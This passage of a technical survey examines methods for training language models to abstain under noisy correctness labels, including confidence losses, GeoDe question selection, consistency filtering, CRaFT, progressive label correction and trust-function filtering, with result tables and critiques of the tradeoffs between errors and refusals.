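Here CE is cross-entropy, f is the student's predicted probability, f_w is the supervisor's, and f̂ is f rounded to 0 or 1, with the cut-off set so that half the examples in each batch round to 1. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

The formula is equivalent to training on the blended target (1 − α)·f_w + α·f̂. Suppose a supervisor gives "answer" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. The target is 0.65 with α = 0.5 and 0.825 with α = 0.75, so both targets favor "answer", as the student does. As long as the student's prediction rounds to 1, the target is at least α, even if the supervisor gives "answer" a probability of zero. The loss therefore tends to preserve the student's early predictions, including any mistaken ones about which questions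 it can answer correctly.

At the largest gap that Burns and colleagues tested on standard language tasks, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training. Generalized cross-entropy did not improve on cross-entropy in their preliminary tests, though they had not tuned it carefully.

The confidence loss is awkward for abstention because it rounds the model's predictions at the midpoint of each batch. This assumes that the model should answer half of the questions, but that share is something training is meant to determine. Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the split from the supervisor's predictions when the labels are unbalanced, but a lenient supervisor would then make the model lenient too. They also got negative results with related confidence losses when one label was much more common than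 the other.

The blended target also inflates confidence. With α = 0.5, a question on the "answer" side with η̄ = 0.6 has a target of 0.8. If λ = 3, the usual cut-off is 0.75, so a developer who applies it will release the answer even though the labels support a confidence of only 0.6.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested modified losses with openly available models. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 21 language datasets where there was room for improvement. The group tried three changes to cross-entropy, and none was convincingly better:

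- The confidence loss beat cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain could have been chance (p = 0.135 in one test and 0.079 in another).
- An entropy loss used the student's unrounded predictions in the blended target, which penalises indecision more gently.
- A confidence-window loss trained only on examples where the student was unsure. Under boundary-concentrated noise, this would select many of the least reliable honesty labels.

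EleutherAI's result does not contradict the large gain in the original experiments, because Burns and colleagues also found little effect at comparable model sizes. EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. It measured success by AUC, which depends only on the order of the predictions, so a loss could change when a model abstains without changing the AUC.

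### Retraining on confident examples

Some supervisor errors come from spurious correlations, in which a feature often accompanies the right label without determining it. A classifier may learn to recognise waterbirds by the water behind them and then mislabel those photographed on land. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied such errors in image models whose internal features stayed fixed during training.

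The method first trains the student on the supervisor's labels in the usual way. It then keeps the examples on which the student is most confident and trains the student again on the supervisor's labels for those examples, using generalized cross-entropy. Across four image datasets, this improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative gain ranged from 4.3% to 11.7%, depending on the dataset.

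Liu and colleagues removed generalized cross-entropy and the selection of confident examples in turn to measure the effect of each. When the supervisor had learned the spurious correlation and the student's images were balanced, generalized cross-entropy added 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points of average accuracy, compared with 2.7 to 5.1 points from keeping only confident examples. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data and the student's images were unbalanced, the loss added more, 1.0 to 3.5 points.

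A judge that wrongly rejects answers about former states resembles the biased supervisor, for which changing the loss helped least. Selection helped more in that case, partly because it tended to remove images from the minority group, such as waterbirds on land. In abstention training, selection could remove the unusual questions for which the model most needs reliable labels.

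## Does leaving out borderline questions improve abstention?

A developer who doubts some of the honesty labels can leave them out of the training set. Researchers call this sample selection, and in abstention training it usually means removing the questions the model seems least certain about. This can improve the balance of right and wrong answers, but in several experiments it has also made models more cautious, and that effect is hard to distinguish from a benefit of cleaner labels.

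### How GeoDe selects questions

GeoDe, short for "geometric denoising", is the method that An and colleagues propose. It estimates a model's certainty from its hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model. It works in five steps:

1. The model answers 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, and each answer counts as right or wrong.
2. A linear probe, in this case a logistic regression, learns to predict from the hidden state at the end of a question whether the model's answer will be right.
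3. The probe defines a plane in the space of hidden states, with predicted successes on one side and predicted failures on the other. The program measures how far each of the remaining 78,000 or so training questions lies from this plane.
4. It keeps the farthest 25% and discards the rest.
5. Questions on the success side keep their reference answers, and questions on the failure side get the target "I don't know". The model then trains on them in the ordinary way.

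The distance is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where x is the hidden state and w and b are the probe's weights and constant. The numerator is the absolute value of the probe's log-odds of a right answer, and the denominator is the same for every question. Keeping the farthest quarter therefore keeps the questions whose predicted probability of a right answer is closest to 0 or 1. In a second variant, the probe reads the hidden state after the model has written its answer.

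An and colleagues tested whether distance matters by training Qwen3-8B on three equal-sized bands of questions. The table gives reliability scores out of 100 on TriviaQA and on NQ, a set of search-engine questions. The last row shows the result of training on the probe's labels without selecting questions by distance.

| Training questions | Question variant, TriviaQA | Question variant, NQ | Answer variant, TriviaQA | Answer variant, NQ |
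|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest quarter | 77.6 | 61.6 | 75.6 | 60.0 |
| Middle quarter | 74.6 | 58.4 | 74.1 | 58.1 |
| Nearest quarter | 73.2 | 58.0 | 70.5 | 56.6 |
| No selection | 73.3 | 59.4 | 74.1 | 58.1 |

R-Tuning scored 75.0 on TriviaQA and 58.7 on NQ, so selecting the farthest questions scored higher in both variants. In the answer variant, the middle quarter and no selection have identical overall scores and identical underlying helpfulness and abstention scores, so one of those rows may be a copying error.

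The gain depends heavily on how many questions remain. On TriviaQA, the question variant scored 68.1 when it kept 6.25% of the questions, 73.4 at 12.5%, 77.6 at 25%, 75.6 at 50% and 75.4 at 75%. An and colleagues attribute the low scores at the smallest percentages to too little data, since 6.25% is only about 4,900 questions. Above 25%, the advantage over R-Tuning almost disappears. They tested all five settings on the same questions they used for their main results, so the lead at 25% may partly come from choosing the best of five scores. On the science questions of SciQ, keeping 12.5% worked better than keeping 25%.

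Results for other models are mostly favourable. GeoDe raised the TriviaQA score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 74.4 to 77.1. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.8 points on TriviaQA and lost 0.3 on NQ. These are averages over three training runs, and the paper doesn't report how much the runs differed.

### Ambiguous questions and wrong labels

An and colleagues attribute the improvement to label noise near the plane. As evidence, they sort the training questions into ten bins by distance from the plane and show that the probe's AUC falls below 0.6 in the nearest bin, where 0.5 is chance. But a probe is uncertain near its own plane by construction. If its probabilities in that bin were perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, its AUC there would be about 0.57 even with every label correct.

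A question can lie near the plane because the model gets it right about half the time. The question is then ambiguous, and with λ = 1 either label does little harm. But the model might also answer it reliably, even though a linear probe can't detect this from the hidden state. The ordinary label is then probably correct, and discarding the question wastes a good training example. A question near the plane may also have a wrong label because of a lucky guess or a faulty key, and distance alone doesn't distinguish this case from the other two.

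The comparison of bands doesn't show whether wrong labels or ambiguous questions are the problem either, because GeoDe takes its labels from the probe. Near the plane the probe does little better than chance, so many of the labels it assigns there will be wrong, however good the original labels were. A more informative experiment would train two models on the quarter of questions nearest the plane, one with the original labels and one with labels based on many carefully checked answers. If the second model did much better, wrong labels would be the problem. If both did equally badly, the questions would be too ambiguous for a model to learn much from them.

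Wrong labels also occur far from the plane. For example, the question about Jacobo Zabludovsky's profession could lie well inside the success side even if a string comparison rejected the model's right answer. GeoDe would then restore the right target by relabelling the question, not by leaving questions out. Relabelling without selection had mixed results. Compared with R-Tuning, it lowered Qwen3-8B's TriviaQA score from 75.0 to 73.3 and raised Llama 3's from 74.4 to 75.7.

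The probe also gives high scores to some questions that the model answers incorrectly. *No Answer Needed* (2025), which also predicts correctness from the question alone, found that wrong answers with high scores were often near misses, such as a date off by one or a few years. GeoDe would put such questions on the success side and train the model to answer them, even when it gets the date slightly wrong.

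Some labels are wrong for reasons unrelated to the model's certainty. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) audited a benchmark for abstention and found 17.2% of the labels in one subset suspicious. Some open-ended questions that a model could usefully discuss were labelled "abstain", and some factual questions too vague to answer had a single narrow reference answer. One of An and colleagues' own examples also has a doubtful label. When asked where Latin originated, their model answered "River Tiber", which they counted as a hallucination because the reference answer was "Italic languages". But the document they had given the model says that Latin came from the region around the Tiber. The probe estimated a 72% chance that the model was right.

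### Keeping only consistent answers

A developer can also find borderline questions by watching how the model behaves. An and colleagues tested a stricter version of R-Tuning that samples ten answers to each question and keeps the question only if all ten are right or all ten are wrong. A question with correctness probability η survives with probability

η¹⁰ + (1 − η)¹⁰.

The filter keeps 0.6% of questions with η = 0.6, 35% with η = 0.9 and 90% with η = 0.99, so it removes nearly every borderline question and many that the model knows fairly well. It also removes almost all the errors that come from small samples. Among the surviving questions with η = 0.6, fewer than 2% have the wrong label, compared with 40% when the label comes from one answer.

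With Qwen3-8B, this filter scored 76.2 on TriviaQA and 60.0 on NQ. It is inferior to GeoDe's question variant but not to the answer variant, which scored 75.6 on TriviaQA and the same 60.0 on NQ. An and colleagues conclude more broadly that the filter is inferior to GeoDe. The consistency filter beat ordinary R-Tuning by 1.2 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on NQ. Because the filter keeps R-Tuning's way of labelling, this gain is probably a better estimate of the effect of removing borderline questions, although the filter may also have changed the size of the training set and the mix of labels.

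The filter misses errors that repeat, such as a lucky guess that never varies, which appear to be correctly labeled. It also needs ten answers per question, whereas GeoDe's question variant needs only one pass through the model and no generated text.

Neither comparison shows whether selection improves decisions on borderline questions. An and colleagues report scores for whole test sets. An and Xu's scoring uses one answer from the original model, so it is least reliable on the kind of question that selection removes from training. Scoring those questions separately, with η estimated from many samples, would give a clearer answer.

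### Fewer errors and fewer right answers

An and colleagues also tested models that receive a document containing the correct answer, either alone or with a distracting document on the same topic. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly and incorrectly. The models abstained on the rest.

| Training | Right, helpful document | Wrong, helpful document | Right, with distractor | Wrong, with distractor |
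|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention training | 71.2 | 28.8 | 63.8 | 36.2 |
| R-Tuning | 61.0 | 11.8 | 50.4 | 15.3 |
| Probe labels, no selection (question variant) | 67.3 | 13.0 | 63.3 | 16.8 |
| GeoDe, question variant | 51.5 | 9.2 | 49.1 | 11.4 |
| GeoDe, answer variant | 55.8 | 9.2 | 53.4 | 13.0 |

With only the helpful document, GeoDe's question variant makes 2.6 fewer errors per hundred questions than R-Tuning but gives 9.5 fewer right answers. At λ = 1 it scores 42.3, about the same as the model that never learned to abstain (42.4) and well below R-Tuning (49.2). At λ = 4 it scores 14.7, slightly above R-Tuning's 13.8. GeoDe compares better with R-Tuning when the distractor is added. Its answer variant then makes fewer errors and gives more right answers than R-Tuning, and at λ = 4 both GeoDe variants score above zero while R-Tuning scores −10.8.

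The comparison with unselected probe labels isolates the effect of leaving questions out. In the question variant, selection reduced errors from 13.0 to 9.2 and right answers from 67.3 to 51.5. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is penalized more than about four times as much as a right answer is rewarded. With the distractor, the break-even ratio is about 2.6.

Leaving out borderline questions can shift the point at which a model abstains, because the remaining examples do not determine it. If every question in the training set has a predicted probability close to 0 or 1, nothing in the data shows whether the model should answer at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The mix of labels may then strongly affect where the model abstains. When An and colleagues fixed the training set at 20,000 questions and raised the share labelled "answer", the model gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A filter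 that removes more "answer" labels than "I don't know" labels would make a model more cautious even if every label were correct.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, found a similar tradeoff in longer answers. They broke the training answers into separate claims and removed those the base model could not consistently recall when asked in different ways. If too little remained, they replaced the answer with a refusal. They tested the method by asking a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for biographies of 500 people. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the share of claims supported by evidence rose from 36% to 56%, but the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561 and refusals rose from 4 to 252.

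Becker and colleagues' precision and recall figures imply that false refusals roughly doubled on three tests with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable prompts. On one test, the model refused 47% of answerable prompts, up from 24%. In a further experiment, they kept the number of refusals in the training set at 302 and varied only the share of known claims in the other answers. Raising that share from 50% to 100% increased refusals on the biographies from 13 to 214. Removing doubtful facts can therefore make a model more cautious even when it sees no extra examples of abstention.

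### Similar questions with opposite labels

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, attribute over-refusal to conflicts within the training set. In their example, a model answers "Chicago" when asked which city has Chicago O'Hare International Airport, which is correct, and gives the same answer for Chicago Rockford International Airport, which is in Rockford. The two questions have similar hidden states, but one keeps its answer in the training data and the other is labeled "I don't know", so the model may learn to refuse both. This conflict makes the pair hard to learn even though both labels are correct and neither question need be ambiguous.

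They call this a static conflict and measure it by counting the "I don't know" questions that have a close neighbour labelled "answer". A dynamic conflict arises when fine-tuning changes what the model can answer. After they briefly trained Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions that it already answered correctly and confidently, the probability it gave to the right option rose on 69% of the questions where that probability had been below one half. An "I don't know" label that was right for the original model may therefore be wrong after fine-tuning.

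Their method, CRaFT, uses this brief training run as a rehearsal. It discards questions that the model mostly failed at first but improved on during the rehearsal. From the rest, it keeps the questions labelled "answer" with the most consistent responses and those labelled "I don't know" with the least consistent ones. The ten-answer filter would keep a question that the model always gets wrong in the same way, whereas CRaFT discards such questions first. These confident errors are the hallucinations a user is least likely to notice.

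Zhu and colleagues compared CRaFT with the simple correctness-based recipe on two Llama models and four datasets. They scored each model by its right answers minus its wrong answers times a penalty, which they set to the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers so that the original model scores zero. CRaFT scored higher in all eight comparisons, but in seven of them it gave fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. On multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, switching from the simple recipe to CRaFT lowered Llama 3's wrong answers from 21.6% to 9.6% and its right answers from 63.9% to 53.3%. This is a better trade at any penalty λ above about 0.9, but it does not look like a reduction in over-refusal.

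Selecting by consistency without the rehearsal was less dependable. It beat the simple recipe in six of the eight comparisons, but on TriviaQA it lowered Llama 3's score from 18.8 to 12.8.

*GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang et al., 2025) measures the conflict more directly. For each "I don't know" example, it calculates how far the example's gradient would push the model to refuse other unknown questions, and how far it would push the model to refuse known ones. Examples get more weight in training when the first effect is much larger than the second. This reduces the influence of a harmful example without assuming that its label is wrong or that the question is borderline.

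### What partly known questions teach

Borderline questions can be valuable when the target is the correct answer. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a PaLM 2 model on sets of equal size, each drawn from one of their four grades of knowledge. Accuracy on the whole test set was 43.6% after training on MaybeKnown questions, compared with 40.5% after training on HighlyKnown questions. Most of the difference came from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was 69.9% instead of 60.1%. Accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions was nearly the same.

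Training on WeaklyKnown questions, at the lower part of the knowledge boundary, was less useful. It gave 39.2% accuracy, which fell to 35.4% when training continued until the model had memorised the set. In a separate experiment on abstention, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers only to Unknown questions with "I don't know" and kept the answers to all partly known ones. The model then gave about 36 right and 22 wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong without abstention. They tested only one model and did not compare this method with leaving out the partly known questions.

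A later study supports the value of partly known questions, although it did not involve abstention. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, sorted questions by how often a model completed the fact correctly. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 1,920 questions. Average accuracy was 57.5% after training on questions the model had previously got right between a quarter and half of the time, 53.9% with the best-known questions, and 45.5% with questions it had never got right. The order was the same for the 70-billion-parameter version. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, confirmed that training on unknown facts damages existing knowledge, but their main experiments excluded the two partly known grades.

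Difficult examples can also help a classifier decide when to abstain, provided that their labels are good. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a passage contains the answer to a question. The negative examples were related passages without the answer for some probes and blanks for others. After calibration on the same data, the probes trained on real passages still ranked questions better. For one Qwen model, their AUC was 0.947, compared with 0.923 for the probes trained on blanks, a gap that moving the cut-off could not have closed. However, the task concerns what a passage contains rather than what a model knows, and the researchers blanked the difficult passages instead of dropping the questions.

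*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) keeps partly known questions in abstention training. The method samples five answers to each question and adds an "I don't know" marker to the target only if all five are wrong. Each example's weight rises with the number of right answers, from one sixth for none to 1 for all five. On HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with R-Tuning put the marker on 50.2% of its right answers. The new method reduced this to 11.4%. When all examples were weighted equally, the figure was 22.3%, so most of the improvement came from how the method assigns labels.

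Much of this improvement reflects a lower threshold for answering without the marker. A question with η = 0.3 gets the marker only 17% of the time, because a single correct answer among five is enough to avoid it. The paper's reported rates imply that right answers without the marker rose from about 15 to 26 per hundred questions, while wrong answers without it rose from about 7 to 31. R-Tuning would therefore score higher at λ = 1. On SciQ, the same calculation shows right answers rising from about 36 to 60 and wrong ones from about 9 to 29, so the new method would score higher at λ = 1, but R-Tuning would score higher at λ = 4.

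*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source language models, samples several responses to each question, keeps those that are fully correct or that abstain, and discards those that are wrong or only partly right. A borderline question can then appear in the training set with both a correct answer and an abstention as targets, rather than being forced into one category.

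## Can the hardest questions be kept by correcting their labels?

Label correction keeps a doubtful question in the training set and gives it a new label, usually the model's own confident prediction. In principle, this could save the partly known questions that sample selection discards. But it depends on first identifying which labels are wrong, which is much easier on easy questions than on hard ones.

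### Why small losses miss hard questions

In image classification, the most common way to find wrong labels is by their loss. Networks memorise errors late in training, so a high loss early on suggests a wrong label. *Co-teaching* (2018) trains two networks side by side. In each small batch, each network picks the examples with the lowest loss for the other to train on, so a network's mistakes do not feed straight back into its own training.

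Loss can be used to detect wrong honesty labels far from the knowledge boundary, but not near it. Suppose the model gives "answer" a probability of 0.95 on a question it knows. The label "answer" then has a cross-entropy of 0.05 and the label "abstain" has one of 3.0, so a wrong label stands out. At a probability of 0.6, the two losses are 0.51 and 0.92. No cut-off on the loss can then separate a wrong "abstain" on a question the model should answer from a correct "abstain" on a question where the model slightly favors answering, because both can have a loss of 0.92.

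The rule has some theoretical support. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) proves that, among examples with the same given label, correctly labelled ones have smaller losses than incorrectly labelled ones if the network is already close to the ideal classifier. The proof also assumes, roughly, that true labels outnumber each kind of wrong label, and the rule may fail without this condition. According to *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, selection can do considerably worse under instance-dependent noise than under uniform noise, because it fails to separate correctly labelled examples from incorrectly labelled ones.

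*Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) found wrong labels among the small-loss examples on CIFAR-10 with instance-dependent noise. It also gives the basic argument for correcting labels, which is that a mislabeled image is still useful. The same argument applies to mislabeled questions.

### Progressive label correction

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise*, proposed an algorithm that starts with the clearest cases and works towards the boundary:

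1. Train a classifier on the noisy labels for a short warm-up, stopping before it memorises them.
2. Replace a label only if the classifier disagrees with it and is very confident, for instance if it gives "answer" a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1.
3. Train again on the corrected labels, and repeat until no label changes.
4. Relax the requirement slightly, for instance to 0.89 and 0.11, and continue.

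They prove that this works for a family of errors that they call polynomial margin diminishing noise. In the notation used earlier, where the supervisor rejects a share ρ₊ of right answers and accepts a share ρ₋ of wrong ones, the condition is

ρ₊(x) ≤ c₁ · (1 − η(x))^(1 + c₂) if η(x) is at least ½ + t₀, and

ρ₋(x) ≤ c₁ · η(x)^(1 + c₂) if η(x) is at most ½ − t₀.

The constants c₁ and c₂ are positive, and t₀ sets the width of the band around η = 1/2 where the error rates can take any value. With t₀ = 0.2, c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 1, the supervisor may reject at most 18% of right answers at η = 0.7, 8% at 0.8 and 2% at 0.9. For η between 0.3 and 0.7, it may be wrong every time. This is more permissive than boundary-consistent noise, where error rates must fall steadily on both sides of 1/2.

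The condition suits errors from small samples better than errors from a weak supervisor. It requires ρ₊ to fall to zero as η approaches 1, but a judge that cannot follow the student's answers will reject some answers even on questions the student always gets right. The string comparison that rejects 15% of right answers, whatever the question, also violates the condition. Zhang and colleagues say their family includes uniform noise, but their stated bound excludes such noise on questions with η near 0 or 1.

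### The assumptions behind the theorem

By the theorem, the final classifier agrees with the best possible rule on at least 1 − 3c\*ε of the questions. ε is an error that remains even with clean labels, and c\* is the highest density of questions at any distance from the boundary. If η is spread evenly between 0 and 1, c\* is 2, and an ε of 0.01 guarantees at least 94% agreement. The theorem assumes unlimited data and perfect training in every round. It also assumes that there are questions at every distance from the boundary, with no large cluster anywhere, so it does not apply as stated if a sizeable share of the questions has an η of exactly 0 or 1.

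It may seem surprising that the algorithm can get borderline questions right when their labels can be arbitrarily bad. The explanation is an assumption about the classifier's prediction f(x):

|f(x) − η(x)| ≤ α · E(x) + ε,

where α is a constant and E(x) is the share of wrong labels among questions at least as far from the boundary as x. The prediction for a borderline question therefore depends on the labels of clearer questions, and labels closer to the boundary have no effect on it. Once the clear questions are clean, the classifier is nearly right a little further in, and the region of correct labels grows with each round.

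This is the kind of strong assumption that Im and Grigas found necessary for learning from noisy labels alone. It rules out their pair of situations in which the labels are identical but the right decisions differ. For a language model, it means that good labels on well-known and unknown questions can be used to work out how reliable the model is on the questions in between. That is plausible if the model has one general signal of its own certainty, but less so if it has blind spots in particular subjects. For example, clean labels on present-day capitals are little help in judging how reliable the model is on the capitals of former states.

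The assumption also fits poorly with a flexible network. After correction, every question with η = 0.6 has the label "answer", and a network that fits those labels will give "answer" a probability near 1 instead of 0.6. That is on the correct side of one half, but the confidence score is lost. With λ = 3, the model should abstain on such a question, because answering loses 0.6 points on average.

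### Results on photographs

Zhang and colleagues generated three patterns of noise that satisfy their condition and applied them to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives accuracy on clean test labels, averaged over the three patterns. Co-teaching+ is a later variant of co-teaching.

| Data and share of wrong labels | Plain training | Co-teaching+ | Generalized cross-entropy | Progressive correction |
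|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 35% | 77.2 | 78.6 | 79.1 | 81.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 70% | 43.6 | 42.7 | 38.0 | 44.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 35% | 57.2 | 56.3 | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 70% | 39.5 | 37.2 | 39.4 | 45.1 |

Progressive correction beat plain training in all 12 comparisons, although its lead on CIFAR-10 with 70% noise was within the variation between runs. Co-teaching+ did worse than plain training in eight of the 12. Zhang and colleagues suggest that methods like it are too conservative and train on a small, unrepresentative part of the data.

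The algorithm also raised accuracy under noise that the theorem does not cover. On CIFAR-100, with 60% uniform noise added to the first pattern, accuracy rose from 36.0% to 51.7%. On ANIMAL-10N, a set of photographs of easily confused animals in which human labellers got about 8% of the labels wrong, it rose from 79.4% to 83.4%. None of these tests measured confidence or abstention.

### Correcting answer keys during reinforcement learning

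In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to language models learning mathematics. They found that early in training, accuracy rises about as fast on problems with wrong reference answers as on problems with right ones, because what the model learns from the correctly labeled problems helps it with the mislabeled ones. In every pass through the data, their method samples several solutions to each problem and records the most common final answer. It replaces the reference answer with that answer if the answer's share of the samples has been rising and it is also the most common answer over the passes so far.

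Correction raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 36.1% to 44.9% when half of the reference answers had been replaced by strings the model would hardly ever produce. When a tenth had been replaced, correction made almost no difference (44.5% without it and 44.9% with it). Strings like these waste training data but never reward a wrong solution. Yang and colleagues also used wrong answers that the model itself had produced, which do reward wrong solutions. With these, the average gain from correction across noise levels was 3.9 points.

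This could repair "I don't know" labels that come from a faulty answer key, as long as the model already tends towards the right answer. The supporting theorem assumes that the right answer is more probable than the wrong label at the start. Neither check tests whether an answer is true, so if training makes the model increasingly likely to guess Miami for an American's birthplace, that guess passes both.

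### Filtering, then relabelling

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, measured how filtering changes the difficulty of a training set. A weak supervisor answered each mathematics problem ten times, and its most common answer became the label. They kept the problem only if enough of the ten answers matched that label. As they raised the required agreement, the labels became more accurate, but the average difficulty of the remaining problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale. The share of problems on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%.

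The strictest filtering did more harm than the wrong labels. When Shi and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 only on problems where all ten answers agreed, it scored 22.6% on MATH. The same model scored 27.2% when trained on every weak label, and its supervisor scored 23.8%.

They therefore added a second stage. The student first trains on the filtered labels, then answers each discarded problem several times. If its answers mostly agree, the program restores the problem with the student's answer as the new label. Finally, training restarts from the original student, using both the filtered and the restored problems. The table gives the best accuracy at each stage, in percent.

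| Student and test | Supervisor | All weak labels | Filtered | Filtered and relabelled | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 74.8 | 75.2 | 80.3 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 23.8 | 27.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | 48.4 | 62.4 | 71.1 | 72.9 | 75.7 |
| DeepSeek 67B, MATH | 11.4 | 16.8 | 21.2 | 21.8 | 19.6 |

The paper's main text gives 18.2% instead of 27.2% for Llama 3 trained on all the weak labels for MATH. This must be a mistake, since 18.2% would make the PGR negative, while 27.2% gives the reported 0.36.

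For Llama 3 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the PGR rose from 0.07 to 0.99 and then to 1.21. These increases look large because the supervisor and the ceiling are only 5.6 points apart, so each point of accuracy adds 0.18 to the PGR. The second stage added 1.2 points, or about 16 of the 1,319 test problems. On MATH it added 0.8 points, or 4 of 500 problems. When Shi and colleagues tested the DeepSeek student on about 5,000 MATH problems instead of 500, the best PGR from the smaller test, 1.27, fell to 1.07.

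The table also reports the best of many settings, chosen by test score. Across all the settings for Llama 3, relabelling improved on the corresponding first stage in all 16 cases on GSM8K but only 4 of 15 on MATH. For DeepSeek, the figures were 12 of 16 and 8 of 13. Filtering thus accounts for most of the gain, and relabelling was least reliable on the harder problems it was meant to keep.

The student's new labels also need filtering. On GSM8K, Shi and colleagues restored every discarded problem, labeled with the student's most frequent answer. Accuracy fell in three of four settings and stayed the same in the fourth. The second stage therefore still leaves out problems on which the student gives inconsistent answers, and these include much of its knowledge boundary. Shi and colleagues trained their models only to answer, but for training a model to abstain, the problems still left out after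 both stages would be the ones that most need labels.

### Predicting which labels to trust

Agreement among a supervisor's answers is an imperfect sign that they are right. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) instead trains a small network to predict whether a weak label is correct. The network reads the supervisor's hidden state at the end of each answer, much as GeoDe's answer variant does with the model's own. It learns from a benchmark with an answer key, then scores the supervisor's labels on other benchmarks in the same format. The student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

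For multiple-choice questions, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the predictor on MMLU and tested students on five other benchmarks. A 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% after training on trusted ones and 81.2% after training on true labels. They measure success as the share of the improvement from true labels that weak labels achieve, which was 12% with randomly chosen labels and 96% with trusted ones. PGR measures improvement from the supervisor's score instead of the student's score before training. Because the supervisor scored only 43.1%, the same results give a PGR of 0.83 with randomly chosen labels and 0.99 with trusted ones.

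Part of this success may come from overlap between the benchmarks. With the same supervisor, the predictor's AUC was at least 0.996 on ARC and OpenBookQA, but 0.78 on SciQ and 0.69 on SocialIQA. MMLU is distributed with about 100,000 training questions, including some from ARC and OpenBookQA, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues report an MMLU training set of about that size. If they used this collection, the predictor was probably trained on many of the questions it was scoring, together with their answers. In that case, the SciQ and SocialIQA figures are a better guide to its performance on new questions.

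In a stricter test, the predictor was trained on MATH and applied to OMNI-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the supervisor. Only 69% of the labels the predictor kept were right. A 4-billion-parameter student trained on those labels scored 22.0% on AIME, compared with 19.6% after training on unfiltered labels and 22.9% with true ones. For three 8-billion-parameter students, each with a different supervisor, filtering added 0.6 to 0.7 points.

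Filtering mattered more for a Llama 3.1 student with a small Gemma supervisor. Training on unfiltered labels reduced the student's accuracy on MATH from 45.8% to 43.0%, while training on trusted labels raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% from true labels. About 95% of the labels the predictor kept in this setup were correct.

This kind of selection keeps few of the hardest problems. With the smallest Qwen supervisor, the predictor kept 239 of the 335 easiest OMNI-MATH problems and 14 of the 890 hardest, and only 3 of those 14 labels were right. The student can still do well on hard tests, but such a training set would contain almost nothing about where the student should start to abstain.

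### Did easier examples produce the gain?

Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest that selection creates an "easy-first curriculum". Here the term means only that the mix contains more easy examples, though it usually refers to their order. They tested the idea with chess puzzles, which have numerical difficulty ratings. They trained a control group of students on randomly chosen puzzles with the same spread of difficulty as the trusted ones, but with labels about as unreliable as in the full set.

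| Student | Random puzzles | Random, same difficulty as trusted | Trusted puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.7B | 22.1 | 24.8 | 25.4 |
| Qwen 4B | 27.0 | 29.7 | 35.4 |
| Qwen 8B | 33.7 | 32.7 | 38.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 38.1 | 35.9 | 44.1 |

Easier puzzles account for most of the smallest student's gain and about a third of the next smallest's. They slightly reduced accuracy for the two largest students, whose gains more likely came from better labels, since the trusted labels were about 95% right. Some of the remaining 5% were not real mistakes. A chess program often rated the supervisor's move above the one in the answer key, and replacing those moves with the answer key's slightly lowered every student's score.

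The predictor depends on the format of the task. One trained on chess had an AUC of 0.56 on multiple-choice questions, barely above chance. A developer can check a predictor on a clean anchor set, but a strict guarantee requires many anchors. The formula for the guarantee adds a safety margin of √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate, where n is the number of anchors that pass the cut-off and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee is wrong. With δ = 0.1 and 100 such anchors, the margin is 10.7 percentage points, so even zero observed errors could not guarantee an error rate below 10%.

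### Using the student's own labels

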